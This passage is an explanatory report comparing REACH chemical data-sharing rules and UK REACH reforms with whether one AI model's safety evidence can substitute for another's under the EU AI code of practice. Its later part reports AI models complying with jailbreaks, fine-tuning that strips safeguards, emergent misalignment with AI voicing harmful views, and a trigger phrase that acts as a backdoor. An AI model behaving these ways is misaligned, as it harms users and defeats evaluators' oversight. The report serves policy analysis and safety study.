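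Companies did not have to follow this advice. Two years later, the European Commission replaced most of it with binding rules in *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016). The Commission explained that data sharing had fallen "short of expectations" at the first two deadlines and that small and medium-sized companies had suffered most.

Under the 2016 rules, the earlier registrants must list the cost of each study and the legal requirement it meets, and must also list and justify their administrative costs. A newcomer pays only for information that it must itself submit and for the administrative costs related to that information. The earlier registrants cannot charge the newcomer for the work of establishing that the substances are the same. They must also keep yearly records of costs and payments for at least twelve years after the latest study. If the companies cannot agree on how to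 divide the costs, each pays an equal share.

The last rule settles a question that US pesticide law leaves to arbitrators. REACH also bases the price on cost rather than value. ECHA says data sharing is meant to recover actual expenses and is "not designed to generate profits for any party". If these rules had applied to the weedkiller butylate, PPG would have owed Stauffer only its half of the testing costs, and nothing for reaching the market early.

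Companies can still disagree about how much a study is worth. They can start from the original invoice, adjusted for inflation, or from what the test would cost today. They can reduce the value if the study fell short of modern laboratory standards, or if the newcomer may use it only for REACH. They can also add a risk premium, because the first company paid for a test that might have produced no usable result. In one of ECHA's examples, testing costs €148,500. Administrative costs of €10,000 and a 10% risk premium of €14,850 bring the study's value to €173,350.

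ECHA accepts a risk premium only if the companies can justify it, for instance because the chemical is hard to test. It sees no reason for one if the earlier registrants bought a finished study from someone else. The premium is much narrower than the allowance for failed products that drug and pesticide companies have sought. It covers the risk that a test will fail, and the newcomer pays nothing toward developing the chemical.

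A company that contributes its own study can pay less. In an example from ECHA, one of seven companies owns the best study of a hazard, valued at €210,000, and a second owns a weaker study, valued at €140,000. The second company pays €12,857, and the five without a study pay €32,857 each. The owner of the best study receives €177,142 from the other six, so it bears about the same cost as each of the five.

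### Refunds when another company joins

The 2016 regulation requires a cost-sharing agreement to include a method of refunding earlier participants when others join. Suppose three companies need the same studies, which cost €1.2 million, and each pays €400,000. When a fourth company with the same requirements joins, an equal share falls to €300,000. The fourth company pays that amount, and each of the first three gets €100,000 back.

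If *n* companies have already shared a cost *C* equally, the next one to join triggers a refund to each of them of

C/n − C/(n + 1) = C / (n × (n + 1)).

The refunds shrink quickly as more companies join. Each of the first twenty companies receives €2,857 when the twenty-first joins, and each of the first hundred receives €119 when the hundred-and-first joins. Sending a hundred such payments could cost more than they are worth, so the regulation lets companies take the cost of sending them into account.

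They can also settle up at intervals. In another of ECHA's examples, twenty companies pay for a dossier in 2010 and five more join by 2013. The group spends part of the newcomers' payments on a further study that ECHA has demanded. In 2018 it keeps a small reserve and distributes the remaining €85,000. Each company in the highest tonnage band gets €3,617, and each company in the band below gets half as much, because it paid half as much to join.

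A newcomer with a low tonnage pays much less. Suppose the €1.2 million bought the studies in the table below, the four companies that shared the cost each make more than 1,000 tonnes a year, and a fifth company now joins. The division of the costs is assumed for illustration.

| Studies that become compulsory at | Total cost | Each of the four has paid | Fifth company, at 5 tonnes | Fifth company, at 50 tonnes |
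|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne | €100,000 | €25,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 10 tonnes | €200,000 | €50,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
| 100 tonnes or more | €900,000 | €225,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Total | €1,200,000 | €300,000 | €20,000 | €60,000 |

At five tonnes, the fifth company needs only the studies in the first row. It pays a fifth of their cost, €20,000, and each of the other four gets €5,000 back. If the company later increases its volume to 50 tonnes, it has to send ECHA another inquiry and pay €40,000 for the studies in the second row.

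Equal shares can still be hard on the smaller companies within a band. A company that makes 1,000 tonnes a year and one that makes 100,000 tonnes both pay €300,000, which is €300 per tonne of annual output for the first and €3 for the second. ECHA allows companies to adjust the shares for volume within a band, as long as this does not reveal to competitors how much each one makes.

### When the companies cannot agree

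A newcomer that cannot reach an agreement after at least a month of negotiation can take the dispute to ECHA. The Directors' Contact Group pointed out that the procedure is free and that the newcomer does not need a lawyer. *Article 27* (reachonline.eu) also allows both sides to submit the matter to an arbitration board instead and accept its order.

ECHA judges from the companies' letters and emails to each other whether each side made every effort to reach a fair agreement, but it does not mediate. If only the newcomer made every effort, ECHA can give it permission to refer to the earlier registrants' studies, and the newcomer can then register without a letter of access.

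The earlier registrants can still claim a proportionate share of their costs, or an equal share if they give the newcomer the full study report, and they can enforce the claim in a national court. ECHA decides whether the newcomer gets access and leaves the amount to the companies or the courts. In this respect REACH is a liability rule, like the compensation rule for pesticides. But a US pesticide company can register as soon as it has offered to pay, and argue about the price afterward. A REACH newcomer normally has to settle the price first, so delay benefits the companies already on the market.

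Negotiations over sharing data can take years, as they did in a dispute over the dye Acid Orange 7. The lead registrant, REACH & Colours, belonged to a group that was registering more than 500 dyes. Four companies that wanted to register between one and ten tonnes a year objected to its terms, and the two sides negotiated from November 2012 to April 2017 without agreeing. ECHA then found that the four companies, unlike REACH & Colours, had made every effort to reach an agreement, and it let them refer to four studies on vertebrates.

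REACH & Colours appealed, arguing that ECHA could examine how hard each side had tried to agree but not whether the terms were fair. The *Decision of the Board of Appeal of the European Chemicals Agency* (2019) rejected that argument. The 2016 regulation requires ECHA to consider whether the companies obeyed the rules on fairness, which it could not do without assessing their terms. The Board distinguished assessing terms from prescribing how companies should calculate the costs, which is not ECHA's job.

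REACH & Colours had given the newcomers the test methods, the years and a reliability score for each study, but had withheld the titles and authors. The Board then held that newcomers need these to find out whether they already have the right to use a study, and to check its price. Revealing the titles does the owner little harm, because a newcomer still cannot use a study without permission.

The ECHA Board of Appeal accepted that a group registering 500 dyes could record its administrative hours by activity instead of by study. But it found the group's bill unfair because newcomers were charged for work they did not need. For instance, companies registering less than ten tonnes a year do not have to propose new tests or write a chemical safety assessment. The newcomers also had no reason to pay for meetings of a consortium they did not belong to.

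REACH & Colours had also added 8% a year to the price of a letter of access. It said this covered inflation, the cost of money and the profit it could have earned by investing elsewhere, among other things. The complaint behind the charge has some merit. If one of the first three companies in the earlier example waits five years for its €100,000 refund, it loses about €27,600 in interest at 5% a year. But REACH & Colours had not calculated any of these costs. It had taken the 8% rate from an EU law on late payment. The Board criticized the missing calculation but did not decide whether a company could ever charge for such costs.

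Newcomers can also fail to meet the requirement to make every effort to agree. In another case about dyes, ECHA refused to let a group of companies refer to the earlier registrants' animal studies because the group's conduct in the negotiations showed no real intention to agree. The companies asked the Board of Appeal to annul the refusal. The requirement therefore gives newcomers a reason to bargain seriously before they turn to ECHA.

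## How well has compulsory sharing of chemical data worked?

Companies have used the REACH sharing rules widely, and most registrations rely on a dossier another company filed. But many of those dossiers have gaps, and small companies have found the data expensive. Britain is a separate test of sharing because, since leaving the EU, it has asked companies for studies that mostly belong to someone else.

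### How much companies share

CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed* reports that 13,620 companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances by May 2018, the last deadline for existing chemicals. That is about four registrations per substance. ECHA's *Detailed Statistics on Number of Registrations* lists 9,030 registrations for the 2013 deadline. Lead registrants filed 2,156 of these, and other members of joint submissions filed 6,161, so about two-thirds relied on a lead registrant's dossier. The other 713 were individual registrations, but they are not a count of refusals to share, because some may have come from companies that were the only makers of a chemical.

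The 2018 deadline covered chemicals sold in smaller quantities. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) counted 32,515 registrations for 10,708 substances, about three per substance. Companies that sell low-volume chemicals therefore tend to have fewer others to share the cost of test data with, and lower sales to pay it from.

Companies have kept submitting new registrations since the deadlines passed. ECHA received about 18,900 initial registrations from 2021 to 2025, according to CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations*.

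It is harder to say how many animal tests the rules have prevented. With four registrations per substance, companies might have run up to four tests where one is now enough if sharing had been banned. The rules have probably prevented far fewer tests than that, because many studies were older than REACH, companies in the lowest tonnage band need few animal tests, and some companies would have shared their data voluntarily.

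Sharing data also does not avoid the first test. Stoykova (2025), in *Towards Non-Animal Testing in European Regulatory Toxicology*, reports that the EU and Norway used about 1.4 million animals for regulatory purposes in 2020, across all their laws. Stoykova also finds that REACH has moved away from animal testing more slowly than EU rules on food or cosmetics.

### What access costs a small company

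Companies negotiate the price of a letter of access privately, so a typical price is hard to establish. As a rough guide, *UK REACH Alternative Transitional Registration Model (ATRm)* (2024), an impact assessment by the UK environment department (Defra), put the average cost of a full registration at £103,000 per substance. Companies would save about £75,000 of this if they no longer had to supply the hazard studies. Defra based these figures on consultants' cost estimates and its own judgment, not on a sample of prices paid. The average covers every tonnage band, so a company importing five tonnes a year, which needs fewer studies, should pay less.

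Most companies seem to have coped with the original EU registration costs. Defra cites a 2015 study for the European Commission in which 69–78% of the companies surveyed had absorbed them, 19–22% had raised prices and 13% had altered production. But such a survey can easily miss companies that closed or left the industry because of the cost, so it may understate the harm.

Small and medium-sized companies filed only 1,731 of the 9,030 registrations (19%) at the 2013 deadline, and the smallest firms filed 236 of those. Small and medium-sized companies make up a larger share at lower tonnages. The British government expects them to file 43% of the registrations at its last deadline, which covers the lowest-volume chemicals, according to the independent committee that reviews its cost estimates (RPC, 2026). The burden on small firms is therefore heaviest for chemicals where the fewest companies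 share the cost.

The number of formal disputes is a poor measure of how often companies fail to agree on a fair price, because a small importer that overpays or stops importing a chemical leaves no record at ECHA. Even the companies that took the Acid Orange 7 dispute to ECHA had first negotiated for more than four years.

### Why many dossiers are weak

A company can start selling a chemical before ECHA has judged whether its studies are good enough. The agency later examines some of the dossiers in compliance checks. From 2009 to 2024 it checked 15,500 registrations, or 23% of the total, according to the National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025). For chemicals registered at 100 tonnes or more a year, it checked 34%.

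These checks often find missing data. In 2025, ECHA carried out 214 checks and sent companies 208 requests for more data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). ECHA concentrates on dossiers it has reason to doubt, so this does not mean that 97% of all dossiers are deficient.

German authorities came closer to measuring a general failure rate by screening dossiers for chemicals made or imported at 1,000 tonnes or more a year. For each of several hazards, such as harm to unborn young, reviewers used a fixed series of questions to check whether the dossier contained a suitable study or a valid reason for omitting it. They left cases that needed closer examination for a second phase. In 2018 they reported that about a third of the dossiers fell short. Chemicals in this tonnage band had the strictest data requirements and the largest sales, so lack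 of money is unlikely to be the main explanation.

When companies file jointly, a weak dossier affects all of them. ECHA's checks in 2025 concerned 196 substances but about 1,200 registrations, so a gap in one shared dossier affected six registrations on average. A company that has bought only the right to refer to a study may never see the full report, so it is less likely to notice a flaw. Stoykova cites research in which six of the most common animal tests gave different results when scientists repeated them. If an industry relies on one such test, any error in it affects every company.

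It is less clear that joint filing causes the gaps. A company registering alone would save the whole cost of any study it left out, while one of six equal partners would save only a sixth, so in that respect sharing weakens the temptation to skip a test. Sharing may do more harm after registration, when the lead registrant has to update the dossier and the other members benefit. In its 2026 review of REACH, ECHA named late updates as a problem, along with the availability and quality of data, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

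A proper test would compare joint and individual dossiers for chemicals of similar tonnage and hazard. Without that comparison, the likelier cause of missing studies is that companies assess their own chemicals and are checked only later, if at all. This gives them a reason to omit expensive studies whether they file jointly or separately.

Joint filing also makes a gap in the data easier to fill, since one new study can correct every registration that relies on the dossier. But companies do not always supply what ECHA asks for. The agency considered 70% of the 241 replies it received in 2025 sufficient and urged national authorities to take enforcement action on the rest.

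### Britain asks for data its companies do not own

Britain copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU system at the start of 2021. Northern Ireland still follows the EU version. About 20,000 substances on the British market already had EU registrations, but ECHA did not pass the data to the new British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

The British version, UK REACH, required companies to submit the same information again. They did not have to repeat the tests, but many would have to buy the right to use the results from groups of companies in the EU. Even a company that had already paid for a letter of access might have to pay again. HSE's *Recognising your EU REACH registrations under UK REACH (grandfathering)* explains that British companies can carry over their EU registrations, but warns that their rights to refer to the data may have changed because of Brexit.

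The EU duty to share did not solve this problem, because it covers only companies registering under EU REACH. Britain kept the requirement for data but lost the rule that made the data available at cost, so an owner that has no registration in Britain can refuse to sell access there or set its own price.

Defra estimated the cost at £2.17 billion by multiplying the average of £103,000 by about 21,000 substances. Defra's *Summary of responses and government response* (2026) still gave a figure of about £2 billion, within a range of £1.3 billion to £3.3 billion. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many companies will register each chemical. The 2024 estimate counts each substance once, while its high-cost scenario allows for several companies registering the same one.

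Most of this money would have produced no new knowledge about any chemical. The data owners had already run the tests in order to sell in the EU, so they did not need British payments as an incentive. They could still fairly object to British competitors using the data without ever having contributed, but that objection does not apply to companies that had already paid their share in the EU.

Industry warned that companies might withdraw chemicals from Britain instead of paying. The government responded by postponing the deadlines while it designed a cheaper system. The environmental coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link counts three postponements since Brexit. In the latest, *The REACH (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026), ministers replaced deadlines in 2026, 2028 and 2030 with these:

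| Deadline | Chemicals due |
|---|---|
| October 27, 2029 | 1,000 tonnes or more a year, and certain hazardous chemicals at lower quantities |
| October 27, 2030 | 100 tonnes or more a year |
| October 27, 2031 | 1 tonne or more a year |

Chemicals that can cause cancer, genetic damage or harm to reproduction belong to the first group even at one tonne a year. If HSE adds a chemical to Britain's list of substances of very high concern in the year to October 2028, the data on it are due by the second deadline.

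The delay has left the regulator with little data to examine. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* notes that most of the dossiers HSE had received by the end of 2025 contained little data. HSE therefore concentrated on chemicals that had no EU registration before 2021. It completed 13 compliance checks on these in 2025, and six led to draft decisions.

### The alternative to buying the studies

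The cheaper system, called the alternative transitional registration model, would let companies submit "hazard conclusions" without the studies that support them. A company might report that a solvent irritates the eyes, and give the highest exposure at which it expects no harm to health. The model would apply only to chemicals registered in the EU before Brexit. New chemicals would still need full data.

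Defra expects the hazard conclusions to be the same as in the EU because they would rest on the same studies. The government also intends to follow EU decisions on chemicals unless it has compelling reasons to differ. Britain would move from sharing data to relying on another regulator's results, much as a country might approve a generic drug because another country had approved the original.

In its 2024 assessment, Defra calculated that the model would cut the cost of registering existing chemicals by 71%. The calculation included £22 million for a requirement to provide extra information on how companies use each chemical and who is exposed to it. The government has since dropped that requirement, which it judged unnecessary and a new burden on businesses.

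HSE would gain the power to demand the missing studies later. To estimate the cost, Defra assumed that HSE would use this power for 21 substances a year, usually to request a small part of the data. This would cost companies about £400,000 a year in total, far less than the savings. If HSE needed full data more often, the savings would shrink and companies would again face the problem of buying access.

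Wildlife and Countryside Link asked how HSE could make a well-founded decision to depart from an EU classification without the data behind it. Defra replied that HSE makes official classifications through a separate process, using a broad range of evidence, and does not rely on companies' registrations for them. Defra's reply did not address the cost and delay of obtaining the EU studies when HSE does need them. The model works best if Britain rarely disagrees with the EU. RPC also asked the government to explain more clearly why Britain needs a separate system, given how much EU information HSE can already use.

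Responses to the 2024 consultation divided along similar lines. About three-quarters of respondents agreed that Britain could drop the more detailed hazard information without compromising protection. But 149 of the 241 respondents were businesses, which stood to save money. Of the environmental and other non-governmental organizations that responded, 55% disagreed.

The model also raises a new legal question about whether companies must pay to use the many hazard conclusions that ECHA publishes online. Some companies worry that a data owner could sue if they copied these into a British registration without paying for a license. BASA, an adhesives industry body, complains in *Alignment on REACH bans, authorisations and restrictions alone won't save UK-EU chemicals* that the government has not made clear whether companies may use this public data. If they must pay, much of the expected saving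 could disappear.

The new model was still in draft in late 2026, and Defra consulted on the legal text until November 10 (Jackson, 2026, *Defra Launches Technical Consultation on ATRm*). Companies therefore have fixed deadlines but not yet the final rules on what to submit.

### A stalled revision and a new data platform

The European Commission had planned to revise REACH. Ideas under discussion included making registrations expire after ten years and letting ECHA revoke those with serious gaps. Both would have given companies a stronger reason to keep their shared dossiers up to date. But by August 2026 nobody expected major changes to REACH soon, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026).

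The EU's common data platform on chemicals is further along, since lawmakers have adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2455, which creates it. In the regulation, they explain that public authorities have not shared enough data with one another. The platform will bring together information that the Commission and EU agencies, including ECHA, hold under different laws. An authority assessing an industrial solvent could then more easily find a study that a company had submitted on the same chemical under another law.

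The regulation also requires companies to notify ECHA of studies they commission for regulatory purposes, which should make unfavorable results harder to hide. This addresses a weakness in REACH, which lets the company decide which studies go into its dossier. The platform will not let one company register using another's study for free, so companies will still need letters of access.

### Complaints about sharing and complaints about testing

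Much of the anger over the cost of REACH is about how much data the law demands. A small company may find even its share of a test too expensive, but without sharing it would have to pay the whole cost or leave the market. Lower data requirements for small quantities would help such a company more than a change in the sharing rules.

Other complaints do concern sharing. The 2016 rules on itemized costs address unfair bills like those in the Acid Orange 7 case, but not the delay while newcomers settle the price. Letting newcomers register as soon as they offer to pay, as US pesticide law does, would remove that delay.

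Filling the gaps in dossiers requires more checks and firmer penalties, because a lower price or a faster negotiation would not supply a missing study. Britain had a different problem. The duty to share did not apply across the border, so the European owners of the studies did not have to offer British companies a fair price, and the government found it easier to stop requiring the data.

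## When can one AI model's safety evidence stand in for another's?

Regulators can reuse safety data on drugs and chemicals because someone can check that two products are the same. AI developers have no equally good check. The closest existing rule, in the EU's code of practice for advanced AI models, lets a developer skip some outside testing if its model appears no more dangerous than a suitable reference model. The rule works best when a developer compares two of its own models.

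### Why sameness is harder to show for AI

Chemists can write down a molecule's structure, and a second company can make the same molecule without knowing how the first one did it. For most tablets, a bioequivalence study then needs to compare only blood levels of the drug.

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model responds well. Two companies that train models separately end up with different weights even if the models perform equally well. Blood levels can show that two drugs are equivalent, but no known measurement does this for AI models. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, only samples a model's behavior, so a model that answers a thousand questions well may still give a dangerous answer to the next one.

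Models of similar capability can also have different tools, such as web search or the ability to run programs, and different safeguards, some of which resist attack much better than others. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The American models were generally more capable, so anyone who took greater capability to mean greater risk would have ranked the models in the wrong order for this kind of misuse.

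Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), consider whether governments could license the most advanced AI models as they license drugs, after a required minimum of testing. One difficulty they raise is defining the regulated product. The FDA approves a drug at a particular dose for a particular use. An AI regulator would have to decide whether it was approving the underlying model, a version trained for conversation, or a finished product with search and filters. Customers may then modify what they buy. They also point to risks that can spread, the number of companies involved in building and deploying one system, and deep uncertainty about the possible harms.

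A regulator approving a single model could largely solve the problem of defining the product. A digital fingerprint identifies a set of weights exactly, which isn't possible for a batch of antibodies grown in living cells. The approval could also specify the tools, filters and permitted uses, much as a drug's label specifies the dose. Developers update their models often, so they would need frequent new approvals, but each would still apply to a definite product.

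The argument is stronger against reliance on another model's evidence. A fingerprint can prove that two models are identical, but it changes completely if a single weight changes, so it cannot show how close two different models are. A regulator that wants to reuse evidence has to know which differences matter for safety, and researchers have no general way to tell yet.

### The EU duties and the voluntary code

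The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

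Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, drafted by independent experts and published on July 10, 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta is not on the list, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may also influence what governments elsewhere expect of AI developers.

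The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a nonprofit's online copy of the official text, sets out the procedure. Before releasing a model, a developer identifies the risks, evaluates the model and decides whether each risk is acceptable. If one is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It always has to consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
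- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report is normally due by the day of release, but the AI Office does not have to approve it. This is more like registering a chemical under REACH than getting a medicine approved, because the company judges its own product and the regulator may check later.

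### The rule on similar models

Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a developer compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
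- The developer making the comparison has "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risk is unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models. It assumes the same for another company's model if the developer has all the information, including the model's weights, that it would need to do the full assessment itself.

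Under the first condition, a model already on the market before July 10, 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody ever assessed it under the Code. The chapter's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at that time. The date was a practical choice, since the Code would otherwise have begun with no reference models. But the condition treats a model's presence on the market as a substitute for evidence, as US law once did for copies of drugs approved before 1962.

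The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- After identifying the new model's risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on suitable light-weight benchmarks. These must cover both general capabilities and the capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
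- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference model. It has to justify the whole comparison in its Model Report.

A qualifying model is exempt from four duties.

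| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with few safeguards | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| Update the Model Report at least every six months | If the model qualifies on every risk identified |
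| Publish a summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer |

A developer whose models all qualify also need not publish a summary of its general safety framework. The exemption from outside testing probably matters most, because evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

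Appendix 2 mainly lets an AI developer skip having someone else check its work. The developer still has to do its own evaluations, put safeguards in place and report incidents. Appendix 2 is therefore much narrower than the rule for generic drugs, which lets a company skip the safety trials altogether.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because researchers discover a serious weakness in it, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference. Otherwise it must complete everything it skipped. US drug law is stricter. If the FDA withdraws the original drug's approval for safety reasons, it must also withdraw the generic's.

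Under a separate security exemption, a developer need not follow the Code's rules against theft if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The developer does not need visibility into that other model or a comparison of the two models' safeguards, presumably because stealing the developer's model would give a thief little that was not already available for free.

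### A developer's own smaller model

Suppose a developer has assessed a large model and sent the AI Office its report. It now wants to sell a smaller, cheaper version that it trained on the large model's answers, a method called distillation. The developer has full information about both models and offers them through the same website with the same filters. If the small model scores clearly lower on every relevant benchmark, it will probably qualify.

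A score that is only about equal is harder to interpret. The table assumes that each model answers a separate random sample of questions and that the developer tolerates an increase of at most three percentage points. As in the test for generic drugs, the whole 90% confidence interval has to stay within that limit. The Code does not set such a limit.

| Questions per model | Reference score | New model's score | Interval for the difference, in points | Within the limit? |
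|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 60% | −8.1 to +8.1 | No |
| 200 | 60% | 54% | −14.1 to +2.1 | Yes |
| 1,500 | 60% | 60% | −2.9 to +2.9 | Yes |

On a 200-question test, the two models could score the same even if the new one is eight points better. The developer can run a longer test or show that the new model is clearly weaker. Giving both models the same questions would usually narrow the interval. If the developer only had to show no statistically significant difference, a short benchmark would be easier to pass, as a small study would be for a drug. The Code's call for a safety margin points toward the stricter method, though it lets the developer choose the numbers.

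Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody notices. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model then named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The researchers passed on harmful tendencies in a similar way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models started from different underlying models.

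A small model is less likely to inherit an undetected trait if it learned from the same version that the developer assessed, because tests of that version could have revealed the trait. The risk is greater if the developer used an internal version without safeguards as the teacher. The small model could then pick up a tendency that the reference model lacks, and a capability benchmark would not show it.

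How a developer releases a model can matter as much as how it trains the model. If the developer publishes the small model's weights, users can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. The model may then fail the third condition for risks that those safeguards were controlling, even if it is less capable than the reference.

### A fine-tuned version of another company's model

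A company might download another developer's open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and fine-tune it for chemistry by training it further on a narrower set of examples. Most companies that do this have no duty to assess systemic risks. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

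A company above that threshold needs a valid reference. If the open-weight model came out after July 10, 2025, its developer must have completed the Code's assessment and sent the AI Office a report. Developers that have not signed the Code don't have to follow that procedure, so many popular models may not qualify. The company also needs information beyond the weights, which may include what data the original developer used, how it trained the model to refuse requests, and the results of its safety tests.

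Even with a valid reference, the company would have to show that fine-tuning had not made the model more dangerous. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, removed many of its safeguards. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened the safeguards, though less.

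Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in areas unrelated to the new training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, then asked it selected questions that had nothing to do with programming. About 20% of its answers expressed harmful views, such as that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. None of the original model's answers did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained the same code but showed the user asking for insecure code for a class.

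In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present, but almost never without it. An evaluator who did not know the phrase would have found very little wrong.

These experiments show that a small amount of training can invalidate earlier safety results, and that the company has to test more than the skill it set out to improve. They used training data chosen to cause trouble, however, so they do not show that fine-tuning for chemistry would have the same result.

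Comparisons between models can still be informative with enough testing. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it fine-tuned them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that the modified models performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. They may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI owned both gpt-oss and o3, and it still had to carry out an extensive new study to compare them.

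Appendix 2 will therefore probably do little for companies that fine-tune models. A small modification usually creates no duty that could be waived, and a modification large enough to create one is likely to change the model too much to qualify for the waiver.

### A rival's closed model

In the third case, a follower trains its own model from scratch and finds that it performs as well as a leader's. The leader offers its model only through the internet and keeps the weights secret. The follower wants to use the leader's safety assessment as evidence that its own model needs no outside testing.

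A developer normally cannot rely on a leading developer's safety evidence, because it cannot see enough of the leader's model. A customer can run benchmarks on the leader's finished product but cannot see the weights, the architecture or all the safeguards. The leader may have published a summary of its Model Report, but the Code lets it leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would help someone defeat its safeguards.

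A follower might argue that the Code requires only sufficient visibility and that having the weights is one way to meet that standard. This argument might work if the follower's model is far weaker than the leader's, since the Code tells developers to allow for "a lack of information about the reference model", so its drafters did not expect complete knowledge in every case. The argument would be very hard to make for a model that equals the reference, because the less a follower knows, the wider its safety margin has to be, and an equal model has no margin.

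The AI Office may hold full reports on both models, since developers must submit them unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. A drug regulator in that position would use the originator's file without showing it to anyone. Appendix 2 does not provide for this. It requires the follower itself to know enough about the reference model, so the AI Office's knowledge doesn't help the follower.

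The Code also does not require the leader to share its data or set a price for them. It recognizes the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and information, but leaves companies to make their own agreements. A follower could in theory ask the leader for its model weights and test records, but the leader would be giving its most valuable asset to a competitor, so it is hard to imagine a price that both would accept. In effect, the leader can block others from using its evidence indefinitely, whereas a drug company can do so only until its data exclusivity ends.

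### How the test compares with bioequivalence

The Code's conditions resemble those for a generic drug in outline, but they rely much more on the developer's judgment.

| | Generic drug in the United States | Similar model under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A drug the FDA has approved | A model its developer has assessed and reported, or one on sale before July 10, 2025 |
| Knowledge of the reference | The applicant needs no access to the originator's data | The developer needs sufficient visibility into the model |
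| What has to match | Active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route | The foreseeable ways in which harm could happen |
| Measurement | Peak level and total exposure in the blood | Benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities |
| Limit | 80% to 125%, for the whole confidence interval | No higher, within a negligible margin of error |
| Other differences | Inactive ingredients can usually differ | None that could foreseeably raise the risk materially |
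| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, subject to later checks |

A generic drug has to match the original in both directions, because too little of the drug may fail to treat the patient and too much may harm them. The Code limits only increases in capability, since its purpose isn't to ensure that a model is useful. This makes sense if weaker models are always safer. They often are when the risk is help with weapons or hacking, but not for every risk. A less capable model may be easier to jailbreak, as DeepSeek's was, or more likely to make mistakes when it controls other software. The Code's third condition covers this by requiring the developer to consider differences in tendencies and safeguards.

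However, that condition covers only known differences, so a developer that looks harder is more likely to find a reason its model does not qualify. This gives developers an incentive not to look. The Code partly offsets this incentive by requiring the developer to identify risks and run its own evaluations first. Drug law limits it by prescribing what to measure and what limit the result must meet.

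An AI regulator could copy some of this by fixing the benchmarks, the number of questions and the largest increase it would accept. But precise limits on the wrong measurement would provide little protection. The FDA can rely on a narrow numerical test because decades of pharmacology connect blood levels to effects. AI models are more like skin creams and inhalers, for which blood levels are a poor guide. For most risks from AI models, nobody has established which measurement would be good enough.

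### Changes in tools and models that recognize tests

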